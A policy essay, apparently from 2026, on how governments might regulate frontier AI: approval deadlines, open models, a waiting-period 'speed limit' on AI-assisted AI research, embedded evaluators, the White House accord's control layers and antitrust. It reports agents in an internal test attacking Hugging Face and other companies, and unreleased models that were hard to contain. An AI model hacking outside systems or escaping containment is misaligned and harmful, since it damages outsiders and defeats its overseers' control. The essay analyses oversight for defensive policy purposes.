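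Requiring approval therefore makes sense only for the few models that are likely to be dangerous, and the agency needs a deadline. Legislators would have to decide what happens when the agency misses it. If the model is approved automatically, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through. If the model is rejected automatically, a government could block all such models by cutting the agency's budget. A compromise would be to allow one short extension if the agency gives reasons that a court can review.

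### Whether large companies would capture the regulator

Sacks also accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, meaning that Anthropic would use fear of AI to get rules that only large companies could easily follow. Large companies could bear the cost of testing more easily. Testing that costs $50 million would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue, which was running at $65 billion in August, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

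Amodei answers that the rules Anthropic supports usually exempt companies whose revenue or spending on training is below a certain amount, or cover only the most advanced models. This protects start-ups but can also let a dangerous model through. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced one of the world's best models from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude that an agency should define which models the law covers, since it can update the definition without a new statute. A quick, cheap screening test could then exempt weak models however much they cost to train, and the government could pay for a small company's full test.

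Keeping the review framework secret favours large companies more than testing does. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that only large companies have read the White House framework, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Start-ups that haven't seen the framework cannot prepare for its tests. Some test questions have to stay secret so that developers cannot train their models on the answers, but the government could publish which abilities it tests for, what counts as failing and how to appeal.

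### Models that anyone can download

Guerreiro and colleagues' second stage does not work for open models, because a regulator cannot recall them. Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards. A regulator would therefore have to test an open model without its safeguards and demand stronger evidence of safety than it would for a model that stays on the developer's servers. A developer could first sell access through its own servers for some months and publish the model only if nothing serious went wrong.

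Existing American policy does nearly the reverse. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House framework leaves out open models, and quotes a lobbyist saying that it was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. He has a point about foreign developers, but an approval law could still make an unapproved model harder to run at scale by stopping American cloud companies from hosting it. The law would do little about a criminal with a few chips of his own.

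This also weakens the case for blocking an American model that is no more dangerous than one already available for download. The regulator should ask how much harm a release would add. A release may add very little harm from hacking if rivals are only months behind, though those months give defenders time to repair their systems.

### Whether government would do worse than the market

Sceptics of regulation who accept that AI is dangerous often doubt that governments would make it safer. Politicians have weak reasons to prevent a global catastrophe, because most of the victims live in other countries and the harm may come after the next election. They have much stronger reasons to protect organised groups, such as copyright owners, and to race other countries for military AI. Good laws can also have harmful effects later. America's National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires studies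 of major projects' environmental effects, and these studies now delay solar farms and power lines.

Winter and Bullock, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, have some sympathy with this. They blame excessive regulation of nuclear power for hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. But they point out that hardly anyone would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, and they expect governments to step in if AI becomes militarily important. An unprepared government would then regulate badly and in a hurry.

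The events of June support both sides. Officials acted arbitrarily, as the sceptics would expect, but they did so without any approval law. A month earlier, Loesel (2026) had warned in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that mandatory government approval of models becomes a tool of political power, and had preferred voluntary testing. The administration then used a nominally voluntary scheme and an old export law to get much the same power. A statute with published standards, deadlines and appeals would have constrained officials more than having no statute did. But it would not make them competent, and a regulator whose tests catch fewer than half of dangerous models could give the public false confidence.

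### Regulating use instead

Another objection is that the law should govern what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposed SB 1047, compares a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. The motor's maker cannot know which, and a rule strict enough for bombs would be absurd for blenders. Many fields already have rules on use, and the June order takes the same approach by directing prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI for hacking.

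Ng is right about most harms. A bank that uses a model to judge loan applications should answer for unfair decisions, and a test before release would reveal little about them. His argument is weaker where a single misuse could kill thousands, because the threat of prison does not deter everyone and nobody can reverse the result. It also depends on having a user to hold responsible, but an agent that attacks other people's computers on its own initiative may be working for a customer who asked for nothing illegal. And unlike a motor, a model can supply the expertise to build a bomb. For the same reason, governments restrict the sale of explosives as well as their use.

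### Building the capacity first

Winter and Bullock would postpone most of these decisions. They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on being able to regulate well later, a strategy they call "radical optionality". They want developers to report to the government on their models and let outsiders audit their safety plans, and they want public bodies and independent groups to do more testing. They also favour conditional rules, which lawmakers write in advance and which apply only if a specified danger appears.

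The burden on companies would be small. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and the Trump administration abandoned would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost. Winter and Bullock argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is worth paying for if it might improve the outcome of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution.

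Current spending on testing is tiny compared with what better testing could be worth. In the earlier example, each percentage point of detection adds $300 million to the expected value of testing a single model. Congress gave the government's main AI testing body at most $10 million for all of 2026. Spending "almost without limit" would still go too far, because a government that funds everything has no way to tell good tests from bad ones.

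Deciding when preparation should end is harder. Winter and Bullock, writing in April, accept that stronger rules may be necessary once serious dangers appear. By the end of the summer, OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies and the government had forced two models off the market. That seems to meet their condition, at least for hacking, so Congress could require hacking tests now while agencies develop better tests for biology and loss of control. A developer could still run a dangerous model in its own laboratory for months before seeking permission to release it.

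## Setting rules for models inside the laboratory

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so a law that applied only at release would have come too late. Unreleased models can also harm outsiders in less visible ways. A thief can copy one, or its developer can use it to build a stronger model before anyone outside the company has examined it.

These dangers grow as the models companies use internally become more capable than the ones they sell. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

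Requiring approval before release could even encourage companies to keep models in-house. Suppose a model would bring in $4 billion a year from customers and save its developer another $6 billion a year in research costs. If an agency refuses to approve its release, the developer loses the $4 billion but can still save the $6 billion by using the model internally, and outsiders still face the risk that the model will be stolen or escape.

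### Amodei's two essays

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: the attack on Hugging Face, and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he thinks has made progress drastically faster since the summer. He believes a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

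1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. They check its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

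Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. In November, Amodei turned the plan into five principles for legislation. According to Parekh, they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What a law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use; disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports, but chooses what goes in them |
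| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed testers, with power to block a release or a training run | Accepts outside assessment by METR, which has no legal power to block anything |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Has METR, SecureBio and Accenture working inside the company |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve later ones | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
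| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards | Has delayed one training run and some releases |

The November principles would let the government block a model's training, whereas the testing bill that Anthropic proposed in June would only have let it block a release. Parekh calls this new power close to a licence to train, and notes that it received less attention than the speed limit. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent officials from making arbitrary or secret decisions like those they made about Anthropic's models in June.

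In September he left open two ways to pace the frontier. A government could limit the computing power companies use for capabilities research, or it could block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he is now more enthusiastic about blocking, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. That is an advantage, but officials can count chips much more reliably than they can measure safety. He suggests that Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when to block a model. This is apparently the new name of the government's main AI testing body, which would need a far bigger budget for the job.

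*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how Amodei wants federal law to let states go further in most areas and to leave existing liability in force. He supports liability for negligence, which would cost Anthropic less than Weil's strict liability.

### What the speed limit delays

Recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of work. Developers have for years used models to write code that filters training data, which Amodei considers unremarkable. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next one, with no human involvement or understanding. He thinks AI cannot yet do this but may soon be able to, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it. He uses the waiting period to draw a line between the two.

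During the wait, a developer could not use its new model to make future frontier models more capable, though it could still use its older models for that research. Anthropic's version also lets safety and security teams use the new model immediately.

The 60 to 90 days are a starting point, and an agency could raise the number substantially. One argument for a wait of about that length is that outsiders need time to test a model before it influences its successor. The 30 days in the June executive order may be too short for such testing.

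The wait delays research by much less than its full length. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster. With the old model, they do in 60 days what would have taken 50 with the new one, so the wait delays them by 10 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, the delay is 30 days. The rule therefore slows a developer most when a model is a big improvement, which is also when outsiders have the most to check.

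Using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait after each new model would delay superintelligence by a total of 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström made a rougher estimate of 84 days for Anthropic's 14-day wait, assuming that six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop and that research halts completely during each wait. He considers even this number optimistic.

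Nobody can check such forecasts yet, but both calculations give delays well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days when the wait is 14 days and 2.1 days when it is 60. If the second ratio held, delaying superintelligence by a year would require waiting almost six months after each model. A 60-day wait is more useful for inspecting a model before it does research than for delaying superintelligence.

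### Why Anthropic began with 14 days

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the short wait as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with rivals. Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer. He has also written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

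Anthropic would lose half of a 60-day lead with every new model if the model doubled its research speed and Anthropic alone waited 60 days to use it. If the law made its rivals wait too, they would lose about as much time. This is the same problem faced by the two developers who both skip safety tests, and it is a good reason for the legal wait to be longer than a voluntary one.

That argument is a weaker defence of a number as low as 14. If new models speed up research by only 20%, a 60-day wait would set Anthropic back 10 days per model, which it could probably tolerate. If they double its speed, the wait would put Anthropic at a serious competitive disadvantage, but the danger it is supposed to address would also be serious. The evidence suggests that AI already speeds up research a lot. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help,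 though that is relative to having no AI rather than to having the previous model.

Häggström objects on moral grounds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, even if its competitors don't. Amodei rejects the premise because he believes careful developers can make the risks very small. He also argues that a leading company can get others to adopt better practices, for example when job candidates tell the firms they turned down that they chose Anthropic for its safety work. Mowshowitz replies that a leader also makes the others race faster. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front.

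### The delayed training run

Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. It is using the time to make the model harder to steal and to improve its alignment. The company says that no incident prompted the delay and that it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Constantin reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

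Some reports confused this with a separate decision about sales. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. A pause in releases does not by itself restrict what employees do with a model. Anthropic did delay full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and that delay addresses harm from inside the laboratory more directly.

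Anthropic has a large commercial interest at stake. It went public in November at $83 a share. The price had fallen below that a week before the company announced the delay, and it rose by about 7% when the market next opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One morning's trading does not show why investors bought, but it gives no sign that they expected the delay to ruin the company.

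In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was already ahead of OpenAI and would have its own testing practices imposed on everyone else. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions.

Whom the speed limit favours depends on how lawmakers write it. Anthropic's own wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so a similar rule would slow the leader most, and a company that was catching up might never have to wait. If a law instead compared each model with its own developer's previous one, every company would have to wait and the leader would stay in front. The second version is easier to justify, since a model can help build a dangerous successor even if a rival has a better one, but legislators should know that it favours the leader.

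### What workers, the White House and OpenAI have proposed

Pressure for such rules also came from inside the companies. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not name a speed or a date for slowing down.

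This made the letter easier to sign but left its central term vague. Lifland and colleagues take pacing to mean controlling when AI above a given capability level appears in a country or worldwide. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack proposals that nobody has made and supporters promise benefits that may never arrive. He wants people to work out the mechanisms now, because politicians may otherwise adopt a bad one after the next scare.

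The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, is more specific about controls and contains no speed limit. The signatories were Donald Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Amodei. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

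- Staff monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training as well as in use, and make sure it does not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

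The accord covers training, so it applies to more of the work inside the laboratory than most release rules do. But it created no new legal requirements, and the auditors report to the company's own board. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

OpenAI's rules, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026, require staff to make a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that a model is safe enough for its next use. Models must undergo a review before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. The company must also keep frontier training off the live internet and be able to halt a job quickly. The review before staff use is the most valuable of these rules, because a law about releases would not cover that step. However, OpenAI judges its own safety cases, and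 the one supporting its September training run proved wrong. Parekh notes that Altman and Brockman's essay on shared limits names no government role and no means of enforcement.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases would work even with outside auditors. Nobody currently knows how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on disputed judgements while under heavy pressure to let work continue. Companies might then continue dangerous work with the auditors' approval. Westover also argues that a rule that stops a developer only when its models are close to dangerous may take effect too late, and that spies could steal new research methods from a company that had never built a dangerous model.

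### Evaluators and bank supervisors

Anthropic's published reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He proposes embedded evaluators as a remedy and compares them to the supervisors who work inside large banks.

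Karpf answers that supervisors are in the banks only because the government requires it, and that banks cooperate because they fear heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who sits beside those employees and earns $80,000 for similar work will eventually apply for a job there. If the developer matches the salary, the evaluator depends on the company he is judging. Karpf thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it approved before Enron collapsed in 2001.

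Bank supervisors can restrict a bank's business as well as write reports. In 2018, after Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred it from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it managed its risks better. The limit lasted more than seven years. It resembles the rule Amodei wants for frontier models, since the bank could keep operating but could not expand until its controls improved. But legal power alone is not enough. Supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but they did not force the bank to fix them in time.

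Karpf is right that access without penalties gives a developer little reason to obey a costly rule. Suppose a developer would gain $1 billion by breaking a 60-day wait, and the evaluators have an 80% chance of noticing. The fine would then have to be at least $1.25 billion to make obeying worthwhile. Under California's maximum of $1 million per violation, the expected fine would be $800,000.

But evaluators can be useful before such penalties exist. METR published its finding about the speed of Anthropic's research, so outsiders did not have to rely on the company's own account. The November principles would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which addresses part of Karpf's objection. Legislators could address more of it by paying evaluators from a levy on all developers, barring them from working for a company for some time after they inspect it, and letting them report to the regulator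 without the company's approval.

### When rivals agree to slow down

Antitrust law is an obstacle to any plan in which companies slow down together. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to postpone new models could fall under that ban. Customers who lose money from an illegal agreement can claim three times their loss. If four developers agreed on a 60-day delay that cost their customers $2 billion, they could face claims of $6 billion.

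Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, despite the society's argument that cheap engineering would endanger the public. Agreements between companies to go slowly can also be suspect. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that would have reduced smog, and they settled without admitting it.

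Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Companies can sometimes avoid the problem. Anthropic did not need anyone's agreement to wait 14 days, and four executives who each publicly endorse pacing have not necessarily made a deal. Sharing ways to prevent break-ins is also much safer legally than agreeing on launch dates. The accord promises regular meetings on safety standards, which could be legal but would also give rivals a convenient place to discuss their schedules.

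A statute that sets the same wait for everyone is the cleanest solution. Companies would be following the law rather than a private agreement, and elected legislators would decide how long customers should wait. If Congress preferred a narrow exemption like the one suggested for insurance mutuals, it could add an expiry date and require an official to attend the meetings.

### Whether a speed limit is a short pause

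Three questions help determine whether a rule amounts to a pause: does training stop, can capabilities keep growing while the rule applies, and what ends the restriction?

| Rule | Does training stop? | Can capabilities keep growing? | What ends it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-wide pause | Yes, above a set level | Only where the pause does not reach | A date or a condition |
| Legal speed limit | No | Yes, with older models helping | A date for each new model |
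| Block on models without matching safeguards | Yes, for those models | Yes, in models that meet the standard | Adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | The next pretraining run starts late | Yes, including at its rivals | January, if Anthropic is satisfied |

By these criteria, the speed limit differs from a pause. Even with a one-year wait, developers could still use older models to help train new ones, though progress would be slower. The speed limit fits well with Daniel Eth's view of pacing, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine.

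It is less suited to blocking models that lack matching safeguards. If Westover is right that nobody can yet show a dangerously capable model to be safe, an honest agency would have to refuse every such model. This would be a pause with no end date, which Amodei says he does not want. To avoid this, the agency would have to accept weak evidence. Amodei's proposal therefore depends on developers being able to produce good evidence of safety within a reasonable time. A legislator who doubts that they can should expect the proposal to work either as a pause or as a formality.

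### Signs that the rules are failing

Most of the ways to evade these rules leave traces that a regulator can look for:

- Developers train models that fall just short of the definition. If a wait applies only to models at least 20% more capable than the last, three steps of 19% produce a model about 69% more capable without any wait.
- Use of a new model for "safety research" jumps during the waiting period and drops when it ends, which suggests that staff have relabelled ordinary research.
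- Older models improve suddenly during a wait, because the developer has trained them on the new model's answers.
- Evaluators never delay anything, or many of them take jobs at the companies they inspected.
- Victims discover incidents before the evaluators report them, as Hugging Face did.
- A company keeps its strongest models unreleased for longer and longer while its staff use them freely.

A regulator will see few of these signs unless the law requires developers to record which model did which work and to keep those records where neither their staff nor their AI agents can alter them.
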